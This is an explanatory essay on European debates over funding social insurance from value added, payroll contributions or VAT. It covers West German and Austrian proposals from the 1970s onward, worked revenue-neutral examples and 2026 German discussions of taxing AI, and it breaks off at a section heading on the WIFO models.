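# European machine tax debates and the funding of welfare under AI

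## How payroll, value added and consumption can each finance social insurance

The machine tax debates are European disputes, running since the 1970s, over how to pay for pensions, health care and family benefits if machines do more of the work and wages make up a smaller share of what firms earn. In countries such as Germany, Austria and France, much of the money for social insurance comes from payroll contributions, which employers and employees pay as a percentage of wages. A firm that replaces a clerk with a computer stops paying contributions for the clerk and owes none for the computer. If enough firms do the same, the insurance funds lose income but still have to pay for pensions and health care.

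Herbert Ehrenberg, West Germany's Social Democratic labour minister, started the debate over a value-added contribution in the late 1970s, and the Austrian social minister Alfred Dallinger took it up in 1983 (Schratzenstaller, Bach and colleagues, *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe als alternatives Instrument zur Finanzierung der sozialen Sicherung*, 2016). The proposal responded to a fall in the labour share (labour income as a fraction of value added or national income), which had risen strongly in the 1950s and 1960s. Employers would pay contributions on everything a firm produces beyond what it buys in, rather than on wages alone. Opponents and some supporters called this a machine tax (*Maschinensteuer*), although most proposals did not tax machines as such. Some governments instead raised value added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption, to pay for a cut in payroll contributions, which is known as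 social VAT. Worries about digitalisation brought the value-added contribution back into Austrian politics in 2016, and artificial intelligence again raises the question of how to fund social insurance.

Wages, value added and consumption are overlapping parts of one economy. Much of the disagreement stems from what one includes and another leaves out.

### Payroll contributions and the benefit link

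Suppose an employee earns a gross wage of 3,000 euros a month in a country where employer and employee each pay 20 per cent of it in social insurance contributions. The employee's 600 euros come out of the wage, leaving 2,400 before income tax. The employer pays another 600 on top, so the job costs 3,600 and the insurance fund receives 1,200. Real contribution schedules have lower and upper limits. Austrian employers, for instance, pay only on wages above a small-earnings threshold and only up to a ceiling.

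The founders of the French system thought of social contributions as pay. Malinvaud (1998) writes in *Les cotisations sociales à la charge des employeurs* that France built its social security after the war for and with employees, and that people soon spoke of contributions as an "indirect wage". Over the following decades, coverage spread to people who were not employees, but the principle of financing it from wages remained.

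Social insurance benefits differ in their benefit link, which is how closely the benefit a person receives depends on the contributions paid on their wage. Pensions have a strong link. In the main French schemes, a pension equals a set rate, times a reference wage, times the years insured divided by the years required, so someone who earns more or works longer generally gets more. Health care has almost no link, because hospitals treat cleaners and managers alike, and child benefit goes to parents regardless of what they have paid in.

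Herlin (2017), in *Pour une clarification de la contributivité de la protection sociale*, measured how much of French social protection is contributory, using the benefits that public bodies paid in 2014. He sorted them into five grades. The lowest was means-tested aid, and the highest was pension schemes in which each contribution buys points. He counted the top three grades as contributory.

| Branch | Share of benefits with a link to contributions, France 2014 |
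|---|---|
| Old age | 96% |
| Unemployment | 87% |
| Family | 13% |
| Health | 12% |

The small contributory part of the health branch is mostly sick pay and invalidity pensions, which replace a lost wage and so depend on it. Even for pensions, the link between contributions and benefits is weak in places. Part of the French pension contribution applies to earnings above the ceiling, but the reference wage stops at the ceiling, so that part does not raise the payer's pension. Periods of unemployment can also count towards a pension even though nobody paid contributions for them.

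Herlin argues that a contribution linked to the payer's benefits resembles compulsory insurance or deferred pay, whereas one that funds health or family benefits is no different from an ordinary tax on wages. France collected 408 billion euros in contributions in 2014 and paid out 357 billion in contributory benefits, so at least about 50 billion euros of the contributions presented as insurance on payslips paid for something else. The CGT's *Contributivité et non contributivité ou comment détruire la Sécurité sociale* (roughly, "or how to destroy social security", 2025) attacks the distinction between contributory and non-contributory benefits. The union federation says the distinction gained ground in the 1980s and 1990s, when politicians left questions of finance to technicians.

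A machine tax levied on value added comes from the firm as a whole, so it cannot be credited to a particular worker's account. Austrian reformers have therefore proposed moving only employers' contributions to value added, leaving employees' contributions on wages to keep the tie to benefits. Their plans for replacing particular contributions also left out unemployment and accident insurance. Schratzenstaller and colleagues note that this is probably because insurance outweighs redistribution in those branches.

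### Gross and net value added

A firm's gross value added is its output minus the goods and services it buys in. The same sum has to end up as somebody's income or go towards replacing worn-out equipment, so one can also reach it from the other side:

gross value added = output − bought-in goods and services

gross value added = wages + profit + interest + rent + depreciation

net value added = gross value added − depreciation

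Depreciation is the value that machines and buildings lose over the year. The subtractive method calculates value added by subtracting from output, while the additive method adds up the incomes.

The Washington State Department of Revenue's *Calculating the Base for a Value-Added Tax (VAT)* (2022) runs one imaginary firm through both. The firm sells goods for 100 million dollars and buys in 35 million of supplies, which leaves gross value added of 65 million. From the other side, it pays 30 million in wages, 4.1 million in interest and 1 million in rent, makes a profit of 12 million, and writes off 17.9 million in depreciation. That also comes to 65 million. Net value added is 47.1 million. (The department's own sheet prints 64.5 and 46.6, an adding slip.)

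A third option is to deduct what the firm spends on new equipment this year, here 4.2 million, instead of depreciation. The result, 60.8 million, is the base of a consumption-type tax such as European VAT. The three bases differ only in how they treat capital goods. A gross base allows no deduction for a machine, a net base allows it gradually as the machine wears out, and a consumption base allows all of it when the firm buys the machine.

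In theory, the additive and subtractive methods of calculating value added give the same result, but in real accounts they can differ considerably. Economists examined an Austrian plan to replace the employers' health contribution of 3.65 per cent of wages with a levy on gross value added. They calculated for 2003 that raising the same revenue would require a rate of 2.6 per cent under the additive method but only 1.8 per cent under the subtractive method, because the subtractive base was more than 40 per cent larger.

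Much of the difficulty in taxing value added lies in separating a firm's own value added from what it buys from others. Rent is a purchased service in the national accounts, but in 2006 the French local business tax treated it as part of the tenant's value added. Leasing and licence fees raise the same problem. Banks make their money from the difference between interest received and interest paid, and the standard method of subtracting purchases from sales can leave them with negative value added. A self-employed plumber's pay is counted as part of profit, so a switch from payroll contributions could charge the plumber a new levy with no old contribution to cut in return. Timbeau, Blot and colleagues (2006), in *Contribution sur la valeur ajoutée*, examine these cases for France and conclude that none makes the levy unworkable, though a wage bill is simpler to measure.

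### The revenue-neutral rate

Most proposals promised to raise no more than the contribution they replaced, at least in the year of the switch. That condition fixes the rate. The new rate times value added has to equal the old rate times insured wages, and dividing both sides by value added gives

new rate = old rate × (insured wages ÷ value added)

A levy on value added always needs a lower rate than the payroll contribution it replaces, because wages are only part of value added. Using French figures for 2004, Timbeau and colleagues found that a levy of 5.3 per cent of gross value added would pay for a 10-point cut in employer contributions. This implies that wages before employer contributions made up about 53 per cent of value added in the sectors they covered.

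The effects on individual firms can differ from the average, as an example with two firms shows. Each has value added of 100, measured before any contribution for simplicity. Firm A, perhaps a cleaning company, pays out most of this as wages, while firm B, perhaps a power plant, relies mostly on equipment.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 40 | 50 |
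| Profit | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Gross value added | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Net value added | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Payroll contribution at 20% | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Contribution on gross value added at 11% | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Contribution on net value added at about 14.7% | 13.2 | 8.8 | 22 |

The payroll contribution raises 22. Raising the same amount takes a rate of 11 per cent on gross value added of 200, or about 14.7 per cent on net value added of 150. On the gross base, firm A saves 5 and firm B pays 5 more. On the net base, which excludes depreciation, that transfer falls to 2.8. Any revenue-neutral switch therefore benefits some firms from the first day and raises contributions for others, namely those with a lot of equipment or a lot of profit per worker.

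Where there is a ceiling on insured wages, salary above it is exempt from the payroll contribution but still counts as value added. A firm with many very well-paid staff therefore gains less from a switch from payroll to value added than you would expect from its total wage bill.

Neutrality holds only in the first year. Afterwards the old contribution would have grown with wages, while the new one grows with value added. The new base therefore yields more if and only if wages grow more slowly than value added, meaning that the labour share falls. In Austria, private-sector value added rose by 23 per cent between 2000 and 2005, while wages rose by 16 per cent. Schratzenstaller and colleagues cite calculations that a levy introduced in 2000 at the neutral rate would have brought in 900 million euros more than the charges on wages did.

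Suppose firm A buys machines, its wages fall from 80 to 60, and its depreciation rises from 10 to 30. The payroll contribution now raises 18 from the two firms together. The levy on gross value added still raises 22, because wages and depreciation both count towards gross value added. The levy on net value added raises about 19, because depreciation is deductible. The difference matters a great deal to a government worried about machines replacing contributors. The net levy protects revenue when automation turns wages into profit, but does little when it turns them into depreciation. If firm A instead buys the work as a service from abroad, for example from an AI supplier, the 20 that used to be wages leaves both the gross and the net domestic base.

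Estimates of how much more revenue value added would raise than payroll always depended on forecasts. In a report published by the Conseil d'analyse économique, the French prime minister's economic council, Malinvaud argued that it was a mistake to expect value added to keep growing faster than wages. He attributed its strong relative growth in the 1980s mainly to a correction after the opposite movement in the 1970s. He also warned that value added fluctuates more than wages over the business cycle, which is awkward for a fund with steady bills to pay. By one backward-looking calculation, French social insurance would have gained 100 billion euros a year had it moved to value added in 1983. Timbeau and colleagues call this reasoning simplistic, because a switch on that scale would itself have changed the economy that provided the revenue.

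### Charging production or charging consumption

VAT and a value-added contribution are arithmetically similar but apply in different places. A value-added contribution is origin-based, meaning it applies where goods and services are produced, while VAT is destination-based and applies where people consume them.

With VAT at 10 per cent and all its business at home, the Washington firm charges its customers 10 million dollars in tax, subtracts the 3.5 million charged on its supplies and the 0.42 million charged on its new equipment, and pays 6.08 million. If it exports a fifth of its output, it charges no VAT on the exports but still subtracts the same amounts, so it pays 4.08 million. If instead it sells everything at home but imports all its supplies and equipment, it has no domestic tax to subtract and pays the full 10 million. A 10 per cent levy on the firm's gross value added would come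 to 6.5 million in all three cases, because the levy does not depend on where its customers live or where its supplies come from.

| | VAT | Value-added contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | Free of tax | Included |
| Imports | Taxed | Not taxed |
| New machines | Tax credited at purchase | No relief on a gross base; gradual relief on a net base |
| How the tax office assesses it | From invoices, monthly or quarterly | From annual accounts |

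In *A Better Local Business Tax*, Bird (2014) recommends a levy on net value added as a local tax for Canadian cities. He describes it as in effect a tax on production, covering investment as well as consumption. If such a levy financed an insurance fund, it would have to be collected through advance payments and settled later, because an employer knows its wage bill every month but its value added only after the books close.

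Payroll contributions are also origin-based. They fall on what a country produces, whether it is sold at home or abroad, but not on what it imports. Moving from payroll to value added therefore keeps the charge on domestic production but redistributes it among producers, as with firms A and B. Moving from payroll to VAT removes the charge from exports and applies it to imports as well as to domestic goods sold at home. The French finance ministry, replying in December 2006 to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 101811*, called this asymmetry the main argument for social VAT. French exporters would keep the saving on contributions, while foreign firms selling in France would pay the higher VAT without any cut in their contributions. The ministry said the advantage would last only if French firms did not keep the saving as profit and higher consumer prices did not push wages back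 up.

The resemblance between the two taxes also matters legally because EU law forbids member states from levying a second tax with the character of VAT. This is one reason some designers of value-added contributions have preferred the additive method.

### Who pays, and whether the wider base is neutral

These figures don't show the levy's incidence, meaning who bears it once prices, wages and profits have adjusted. Schratzenstaller and colleagues distinguish between who is legally obliged to pay, who legislators intend to bear the burden, and who actually bears it. Firms pay VAT to the state, but legislators intend consumers to bear it, and consumers mostly do. A value-added contribution is meant to fall on profits and capital, but it might not. If firms can raise their prices, consumers bear the burden, and poor households bear relatively more because they spend a larger share of their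 income. If foreign competition prevents firms from raising prices, they may invest less or invest abroad, and over the years lower wages can absorb part of the charge.

Workers who see a contribution as buying them a pension may accept a lower wage in exchange. *Does Tax-Benefit Linkage Matter for the Incidence of Payroll Taxes?* (Bozio, Breda and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence from French reforms that workers bear such contributions in full, but bear only a limited share of employer contributions that are not linked to benefits.

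Supporters of the wider base say that it is neutral between labour and capital. They argue that payroll contributions raise the cost of workers but not of machines, which encourages firms to choose machines, and that charging wages, profit and depreciation at one rate removes this incentive. Timbeau and colleagues estimate that, for a typical French firm whose labour costs are 66 per cent of value added, moving one per cent of value added from payroll contributions to the new levy lowers the cost of labour by about 0.5 per cent and raises the cost of capital by about 1 per cent. Aghion and Cohen, who oppose the idea, list two further reasons for its support in *Note sur le projet d'élargissement de l'assiette des cotisations employeurs de Sécurité sociale*. Advocates also believe that high labour costs drive firms abroad, and that a system that now covers everyone should not be funded from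 wages alone.

The strict version of this argument requires depreciation to be included in the tax base, because wear on a machine is part of the cost of using it. Another advantage of this gross base is that a firm gains nothing by relabelling profit as depreciation. The French finance ministry estimates that 35 per cent of a gross levy would fall on capital and 65 per cent on labour, compared with 23 and 77 per cent for a net levy.

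Critics see that 35 per cent as a tax on investment. Malinvaud called the taxation of depreciation an "aberration" in a system that leaves bought-in materials untaxed. Flour used up in a bakery and an oven used up over ten years are both inputs, and he saw no reason to tax one and not the other. Timbeau and colleagues, who broadly favoured the levy, concede the point with an example. A firm buys a patent for 30, uses it for two years and earns 15 from it each year, so it makes no profit. A 5 per cent levy on gross value added nevertheless costs the firm 1.5 more than if it had never bought the patent, although the patent's maker has already paid the levy on its own value added. The firm avoids the extra 1.5 if it hires engineers to develop the patent in-house. A net base also avoids it, because the firm deducts the patent's depreciation, but the levy then falls only on the profit from physical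 capital and no longer on the capital itself.

Aghion and Cohen add that new equipment often brings new technology into a firm, so a charge on investment may slow productivity growth as well as capital accumulation. They prefer VAT, which they regard as neutral in a firm's choice between workers and machines.

Both sides claim neutrality, and which is right depends a good deal on how closely benefits are tied to contributions. An employer contribution that buys the worker something of equal value is part of the wage and distorts little, so replacing it with a levy that also hits capital introduces a distortion where there was hardly any. If the worker gets no particular benefit in return, the contribution is simply a tax on employing people, and spreading it over all value added makes the system more neutral. The neutrality argument for a levy on value added is therefore strongest for family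 benefits and health care and weakest for pensions, where the West German debate began.

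## West Germany: the machine contribution for pensions

West Germany had already considered and rejected a change to the contribution base before Ehrenberg took up the idea. After the 1957 pension reform, small firms complained that wage-based contributions put them at a disadvantage against large competitors with more machinery. The economics ministry commissioned a study from the economist J. H. Müller, who found in 1959 that small and medium-sized firms did generally rely more on labour than large ones in the same industry. He still advised against a change because he thought it would mean giving up the insurance system.

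In 1963 two Cologne economists, Watrin and Meyer, pointed out that the complaint depended on the definition of fair competition. It fails if a charge is fair when a firm's costs match the costs to the whole economy, but stands if a charge is fair only when it leaves the cost relations between firms unchanged. The government decided in 1965 to keep basing contributions on wages. Scherf, who recounts this history in *Die beschäftigungspolitische und fiskalische Problematik der Arbeitgeberbeiträge zur Rentenversicherung* (1987), notes that the government was unsure whether another base would help small firms at all.

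### How Ehrenberg's idea became SPD policy

When Ehrenberg reopened the question in 1979, the main worry was unemployment. Economists in France, Belgium and the Netherlands had argued a few years earlier that rising payroll charges were pushing firms to replace workers with machines. Ehrenberg made the same argument about West Germany and said it was only logical that machines should one day, figuratively speaking, pay part of the contributions.

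Opponents replied that the machine contribution would slow investment. The economist Molitor warned in 1980 that a firm which forgoes cost-cutting machinery to save some jobs may later have to close and lose all of them. Ehrenberg answered that the contribution would make only job-cutting investment less profitable, not investment in extra capacity. His answer is roughly right for a new plant that uses labour and capital in average proportions, because the saving on its workers offsets the charge on its machines. But a new plant with few workers would pay more, even if it replaced no one.

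By 1986 the proposal was in a draft social policy programme of the Social Democratic Party (SPD). Employers would pay their pension contribution on gross value added, and employees would keep paying theirs on wages. Health and unemployment insurance would stay as they were, and employers as a whole would pay no more than before. Reformers concentrated on pensions because the scheme was large and the number of pensioners was going to rise relative to the number of workers. The Greens also wanted to draw on value added, but to pay for a basic pension.

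Krupp, Niemeyer and Bäcker (1987) set out competing views of pension reform in separate essays in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*. Hans-Jürgen Krupp was president of the economic research institute DIW, and Werner Niemeyer headed the social insurance department of the labour ministry. Gerhard Bäcker wrote a detailed criticism of the SPD's plan, even though he worked at the trade unions' research institute.

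Each side had commissioned its own economists by then, and Bäcker names four studies:

| Study | Commissioned by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Hujer and Schulte zur Surlage, 1980 | The SPD-led government | Value added as a base for employers' contributions |
| Schmähl, Henke and Schellhaaß, 1984 | The association of pension insurers | Economic effects of the machine contribution |
| Elixmann and colleagues, 1985 | The labour ministry under the Christian Democrat-led government | Effects of alternative bases on the whole economy |
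| Rürup, 1986 | The SPD parliamentary group | Effects on the structure of the economy |

Hujer and Schulte zur Surlage favoured basing employers' contributions on the income of all factors of production, but they accepted that the labour share was not yet falling and need not fall in future. Schmähl (2009), in *Sachgerechte Finanzierung der Sozialversicherung als politische Aufgabe*, called the results of 1980s research rather sobering for advocates of the change. He writes that the effects on firms' costs were only a first step, because firms then respond to them, and that simple predictions are hardly possible.

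### Winners and losers

In 1978 employers paid 9 per cent of insured wages into the pension scheme. Raising the same amount from gross value added would have taken a rate of 3.68 per cent. Setting the two charges equal shows which firms would have gained:

9% × insured wages = 3.68% × gross value added

insured wages ÷ gross value added = 3.68 ÷ 9 ≈ 41%

Firms whose insured wages exceeded 41 per cent of their value added would have paid less, and firms below that share would have paid more. For example, the contribution of an engineering company with value added of DM 100 million and insured wages of DM 60 million would have fallen from DM 5.4 million to DM 3.68 million.

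Bäcker reports that manufacturing, mining and construction would have paid less, with oil refining the one exception. Despite automation, manufacturing still employed many people for what it produced, and the makers of machinery, vehicles and electrical equipment would have been among the main winners. The popular slogan, which had robots paying for the workers they replaced, implied nearly the opposite, that factories would lose and services would gain.

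Farming and trade would have paid more, for reasons that had little to do with machines. Many people in these sectors were self-employed or worked in a family business. Their earnings are part of value added, but no employer had ever paid pension contributions on them. Energy suppliers, the post office and landlords would have paid more because of heavy depreciation on their plant, networks and buildings. Energy and water companies would have paid 45.6 per cent more, which at the rates above implies that insured wages were only about 28 per cent of their value added. Banks would also have paid more, so insured wages must have been a small part of their value added too.

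The state would have gained as an employer because the calculations counted only wages and salaries as its value added, leaving no profit or depreciation on which to levy the contribution.

The employer's pension contribution was a small part of a firm's costs, so an increase of 45.6 per cent would have had a limited effect on total costs. On average, the gains and losses would have come to well under 1 per cent of turnover and under 2 per cent of value added. Even in oil refining, costs would have risen by only 1.08 per cent of turnover, which Bäcker compares to an ordinary pay rise. Across the whole economy, the change would have redistributed DM 9.9 billion between payers, equal to 1.7 per cent of gross wages or 0.8 per cent of gross national product.

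Industry averages can hide large differences between firms, however. Schmähl cites a 1992 study of German retailing showing that firms in the same trade could fare very differently.

### Jobs and investment

Economists also simulated what would have happened if the switch had been in force from 1972 to 1982. Employment would have been about 25,000 higher and private investment DM 10.7 billion lower. The extra jobs would have equalled a little over one per cent of the roughly two million people unemployed in West Germany in 1987. Bäcker considered the loss of investment equally unimportant because it was within the margin of error of such models.

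Bäcker also thought the theory behind the hope that the levy would save jobs was wrong. It assumes that a firm uses more of whichever has become cheaper, labour or machines. He argued that technology largely fixes how many workers a plant needs, at least for some years, and that international competition makes firms adopt new technology more or less regardless of wages. If so, the levy would save few jobs, but it would not hold back technology much either, so he also rejected the opponents' claim that it would penalise technical progress.

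Later research reached broadly similar conclusions. According to Schmähl, German studies published in 1997 and 2005 found that a switch could raise employment when unemployment was high, but only slightly. If the charge on capital reduced investment, growth could slow, and the levy would then bring in less.

Small effects are to be expected here because the simulated switch changed the base of only one contribution and left employers' total bill unchanged. A levy that replaced all employer contributions, or raised additional money, would shift costs by much more, so these results are a poor guide to its effects.

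### Why a neutral switch brings in no new money

The pension scheme would soon need much more money. If nothing else changed, the contribution rate would have had to double to about 36 per cent by 2030. Bäcker considered such forecasts too gloomy because they did not account for the likelihood that more women would work and people would retire later, but he agreed there would be a gap. A revenue-neutral switch would not close it, because higher payments from some firms would be offset by lower payments from others.

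Supporters were counting on the levy to grow faster than payroll contributions in the years after the switch. As the first section showed, a levy on value added does so only if the labour share falls. It had not fallen in the 1960s and 1970s, when insured wages kept up with value added and, if anything, grew faster. The labour share then dropped from 73.5 per cent of national income in 1980 to 68.6 per cent in 1986.

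If the switch had happened in 1980 and insured wages had moved in line with the labour share, a rough calculation suggests that by 1986 employers would have been paying about 7 per cent more than under the old system (73.5 ÷ 68.6 ≈ 1.07). On a contribution of 9 per cent, that is roughly 0.6 percentage points. Six years of a rapidly falling labour share would thus have covered a small fraction of the 18 points or so in the forecast.

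Bäcker did not want the unions to plan for a permanent fall in any case, because he thought this would put them on the defensive in the conflict over wages and profits. He wanted higher wages and a 35-hour week without loss of pay, which would spread the work over more people and keep up the total wages on which contributions depend. He also asked how politicians were supposed to collect through a clever levy what the unions were too weak to win from employers. It is a good question, but it also applies to his own proposal to tax profits more heavily.

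More than twenty years later, Schmähl reported that wages subject to contributions were a shrinking share of economic output, so supporters of the levy had been right about the direction of the trend. But he also gave reasons for this decline that had little to do with machines. More people were self-employed or in marginal jobs, and the law allowed employees to convert part of their pay into pension savings free of contributions. A levy on value added would still have covered this exempt pay, but Parliament could also have covered it by ending the exemption.

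Employers would have had to pay more in total for the change to bring in new money from the start. The SPD's association for employee affairs wanted to keep the payroll contribution and add a second one on the rest of value added, excluding wages on which contributions had already been paid. Of all the West German proposals, this came closest to the popular idea of a machine tax. Bäcker pointed out that parliament could also raise the employers' share of the ordinary contribution. In the miners' pension scheme, employers already paid two thirds.

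He opposed an additional value-added contribution mainly because he expected firms to pass it on fully in their prices, at least after a few years. Poor households would then lose most relative to their income, and pensioners would help pay for their own pensions. He thought it worse than VAT in this respect, because VAT had lower rates for some goods.

The machine contribution also faced practical objections. Legislators would have needed allowances for the self-employed and an exemption for civil servants' pay, because neither group was in the pension scheme. Landlords would have needed special treatment because buildings make up so much of their costs. Bäcker expected every industry to fight for its own exception, as had happened with the tax system. The health insurance funds, which collected pension contributions, could not have assessed a firm's value added and would have had to rely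 on the tax offices.

### Rürup's case and Scherf's analysis

Bert Rürup, the economist who wrote the 1986 study for the SPD, had been arguing for the contribution since 1979. As Scherf describes his position, Rürup believed that wages would become a weaker base for contributions as machines did more of the work, though he admitted that statistics did not yet show this. His stronger argument was that if contributions on wages had to rise steeply to support an ageing population, workers might resist by demanding higher pay or working off the books. An employer contribution on value added would work like an indirect tax, because firms would add it to their prices and everyone, including pensioners, would pay a little. People would also notice it less than a deduction from their wages, and politicians could raise it without raising employees' contributions.

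Rürup and Bäcker thus agreed about who would end up paying. Rürup saw the rise in prices as a fair way of sharing the cost of ageing between generations, while Bäcker saw it as a charge on the poor. Bäcker also disliked the idea that a levy should be chosen because people would not notice it. He wrote that anyone who wanted people to pay according to their means should look at the actual burden.

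Scherf, then an economist in Freiburg, tested both complaints about payroll contributions, that they destroy jobs and that they are an unreliable source of money. In his model of the whole economy, contributions raise the cost of labour, but they also pay for pensions, which pensioners spend on consumer goods. An analysis of a single firm leaves out this demand.

Scherf devotes much of his analysis to how far firms can pass contributions on in their prices. He also examines how manufacturers price investment goods, because payroll contributions are part of the cost of building a machine. If machine prices rise along with wages, replacing workers becomes less attractive than it appears from comparing wage bills. He concludes that neither complaint holds up for the economy as a whole.

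There was less disagreement about linking pensions to contributions than the public quarrel suggested. Scherf defines a pay-as-you-go pension as fair when retirees receive the same share of total contributions that they once paid in. This requires employees to contribute according to their wages, which Rürup accepted, so the dispute was only about the employer's half.

### A larger subsidy and an energy tax instead

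Employers and the Christian Democrat-led government rejected the contribution outright. They predicted that it would slow growth, raise inflation and damage exports, and some argued that it was unconstitutional. They also saw it as a threat to the principle that a pension is a return for contributions paid on a person's wage.

The labour ministry preferred a larger federal subsidy. The government had always paid part of the cost of pensions from taxes, but the subsidy's share of pension spending had fallen from about 32 per cent in 1957 to about 18 per cent in 1986, because the subsidy rose with wages while spending rose faster. Niemeyer proposed raising the subsidy, then letting it grow with pension spending and increasing it further whenever the contribution rate went up. He expected this, together with slower growth in pensions and later retirement, to hold the contribution rate near 20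 per cent for about twenty years. He quoted the consultancy Prognos, which had concluded that a fundamental change of system was unnecessary.

Bäcker wanted the larger subsidy as well. Restoring it to 30 per cent of spending would have cost an extra DM 17 billion in 1985, nearly twice the sum that a switch to value added would have redistributed in 1978. He disagreed with the government about which taxes should pay for it. He wanted income and profit taxes, and complained that the left was endlessly discussing the value-added contribution while the government cut taxes for companies and high earners. Krupp was sceptical of the subsidy itself. He suspected that people resist taxes more than contributions, because a contribution entitles them to a pension, and he warned that if the money came from VAT, even pensioners would pay.

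In November 1989 the Bundestag passed a pension reform, in force from 1992, that enlarged the federal subsidy and linked it to the contribution rate as well as to wages, but contributions were still levied on wages. When the SPD returned to government with the Greens in 1998, it did not revive the value-added contribution. From April 1999 the new government raised taxes on fuel, introduced a tax on electricity and used most of the revenue to subsidise the pension scheme, whose contribution rate fell from 20.3 to 19.5 per cent. This shifted part of the cost of pensions from wages to energy rather than to profits or machines.

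Schmähl noted in 2009 that the value-added contribution hardly figured in the German debate any more. He thought the problem was that contributions paid for redistribution, such as family benefits, that taxes should finance instead. He estimated that this redistribution took up 7 to 9 percentage points of a total contribution rate of about 40 per cent.

### German positions in 2025 and 2026

The labour ministry considered the levy again during a public consultation on digital work in 2015 and 2016, and commissioned a short study that appeared in 2017. *Wertschöpfungsabgabe im Kontext der Sozialversicherungssysteme* (2025), by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, summarises the findings. The 2017 study found that a levy would probably help employment in the short run but could harm competitiveness, productivity and growth over a longer period.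 It tended to favour taxes outside social insurance if the aim was to make capital contribute more. In 2025 the ministry told the research service that it knew of no significant new findings since the study.

Rürup returned to the idea in a later study with Huchzermeier for a pension research institute. They found that switching to a machine contribution could benefit the economy, and recommended it as an option if digital technology caused large job losses. This was a more cautious argument than the one of the 1980s, since it made the levy depend on job losses that might not happen.

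Artificial intelligence revived the wider dispute in 2026. In August the financial firm MLP welcomed the government's latest pension reform but complained that the debate ignored what AI could do to a system tied to wages (*Eine Rentenreform ohne den Faktor KI ist nicht zu Ende gedacht*, 2026). In early September the SPD parliamentary group planned to call for higher taxes on productivity gains from AI and on large technology companies. The internet industry association eco (2026) objected that this would put Germany at a competitive disadvantage, and the liberal FDP also rejected the proposal (*FDP lehnt SPD-Vorschlag für KI-Steuer ab*, 2026).

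The next proposal came from digital minister Karsten Wildberger, a Christian Democrat. In an interview published by Tagesspiegel on 13 October, he said that Germany must tax the "extremely high" turnover made with AI. He wanted to spend the money on retraining people for jobs such as skilled trades and nursing, but named no rate, base or timetable. *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he retreated the same day, saying that he was not talking about new taxes, although he did not rule them out for later. Experts interviewed in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (Kipper, 2026) said that an AI tax would miss the cause of the social insurance crisis and hurt medium-sized firms. The Left party's parliamentary group took the opposite view and, in its press release *KI-Steuer*, accused the government of having no vision for the technology.

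In November, Hubertus Heil, a former labour minister and candidate for the SPD leadership, described companies' use of AI as a chance to support the welfare state (*Heil sieht KI als Möglichkeit zur Finanzierung der Sozialsysteme*, 2026).

These ideas are less precise than what Ehrenberg's party proposed in the 1980s. An official can calculate value added from the wages, profits and depreciation in a company's accounts, but measuring a productivity gain from AI would require knowing what the company would have produced without it. Turnover from AI is easier to measure, but a tax on it would fall on companies that sell AI services and might miss a bank or insurer that uses those services to replace staff.

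The SPD's most concrete plan for social insurance in 2026 was an earmarked levy on all kinds of income, rather than on machines. osna.fm's *SPD Proposes Health Levy on All Income Types, Expands Pension Coverage* reports that a draft resolution for the party executive proposed the levy to help pay for health and long-term care. According to Fiedler (2026), the managers' association ULA responded in February by demanding spending reforms instead and warning that companies were already leaving the country.

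## Austria: the value-added contribution proposed since 1983

Austria's trade union federation, the ÖGB, took up Ehrenberg's idea at its congress in autumn 1983. It complained that social insurance relied too heavily on wages and asked for new or additional bases for employers' contributions, with value added as the main candidate. The press paid little attention at first. Then Alfred Dallinger, a trade unionist serving as social minister, made the *Wertschöpfungsabgabe* a central dispute in Austrian social policy.

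The employees' pension scheme needed money at the time. The number of employees paying in fell by 54,000 between 1979 and 1984, and the federal subsidy rose from 14.7 to 20.8 per cent of the scheme's pension spending. There was less evidence that wages were shrinking as a share of the economy, and supporters, as in West Germany, were relying on a forecast that they would. In *Lohnunabhängige Sozialabgaben*, written for the Vienna Chamber of Labour in 1985, Schwarz reported that wages had grown from about 50 to over 60 per cent of national income in thirty years. They had fallen by less than one per cent between 1980 and 1983, which most observers considered temporary.

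### The machine tax label

The proposal immediately became known as the *Maschinensteuer*, or machine tax. Schwarz, who wanted a change himself, complained that most people in the debate had no clear idea what was supposed to change. Dallinger was partly responsible, because he never presented a detailed plan. With no rate or base to discuss, the public argued about whether the minister opposed machines, and his critics called him a *Maschinenstürmer*, or machine-wrecker.

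Schwarz tried to show that the idea did not belong to one political camp. Engelbert Dollfuss, the authoritarian chancellor of the 1930s, had suggested basing contributions on capital, though his regime never did so. Conservatives who wanted lower wage costs had reasons to like it too. Schwarz also criticised supporters who treated every sceptic as an enemy of the welfare state.

By 1985 it was clear the levy would not be introduced during that parliament, and the social ministry set up a working group on long-term funding. Dallinger died in a plane crash in February 1989. In *Sieg der Killerphrase* ("Victory of the killer phrase"), Weissenböck (2016) writes that the idea ended with his death and blames the label "machine tax" for its defeat.

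That account, written by an admirer, omits that economists kept modelling the levy after 1989 and that government tax reform commissions examined it in 1998 and 2014. Opponents also had a substantive objection. The Austrian models used gross value added, so the levy would have charged firms for the wear on their machines as well as for their wages and profits.

### Why supporters turned to family benefits

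The early debate was mostly about replacing the employers' pension contribution. Schwarz thought this was the wrong place to start, partly because of the benefit link in pensions and partly because the sum was too large to experiment with. Employers paid more than 60 billion schillings in 1984 into the pension scheme, which spends its income immediately on current pensions. A small error in estimating the new levy's yield could therefore have forced the government to find billions in the first year.

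He suggested moving only 2.2 percentage points of the pension contribution, the amount by which the employers' rate exceeded the employees'. He thought the best candidate for a complete switch was the employers' contribution to the family benefits fund (*Familienlastenausgleichsfonds*), which pays for child benefit, school transport and textbooks.

Wages paid for family benefits mainly because of a 1948 bargain. Workers gave up a pay rise they had been promised, and the money went to workers with children. From 1954 the state gradually extended the benefit to everyone's children, but most of the money still came from wages. By the mid-1980s, farms and forestry businesses supplied about 0.25 per cent of the benefit fund's income, while employers' contributions and wage tax supplied more than two thirds. Schwarz saw this as employees subsidising the self-employed.

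The employers' contribution was 4.5 per cent of wages and brought in 20.4 billion schillings in 1984. Schwarz calculated that a levy of about 3.2 per cent of value added could replace it. His calculation excluded farming, public services and half of property management, and included a tax-free allowance for firms. Farmers, whose small payments he had criticised, would therefore have remained exempt.

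### What the WIFO models predicted

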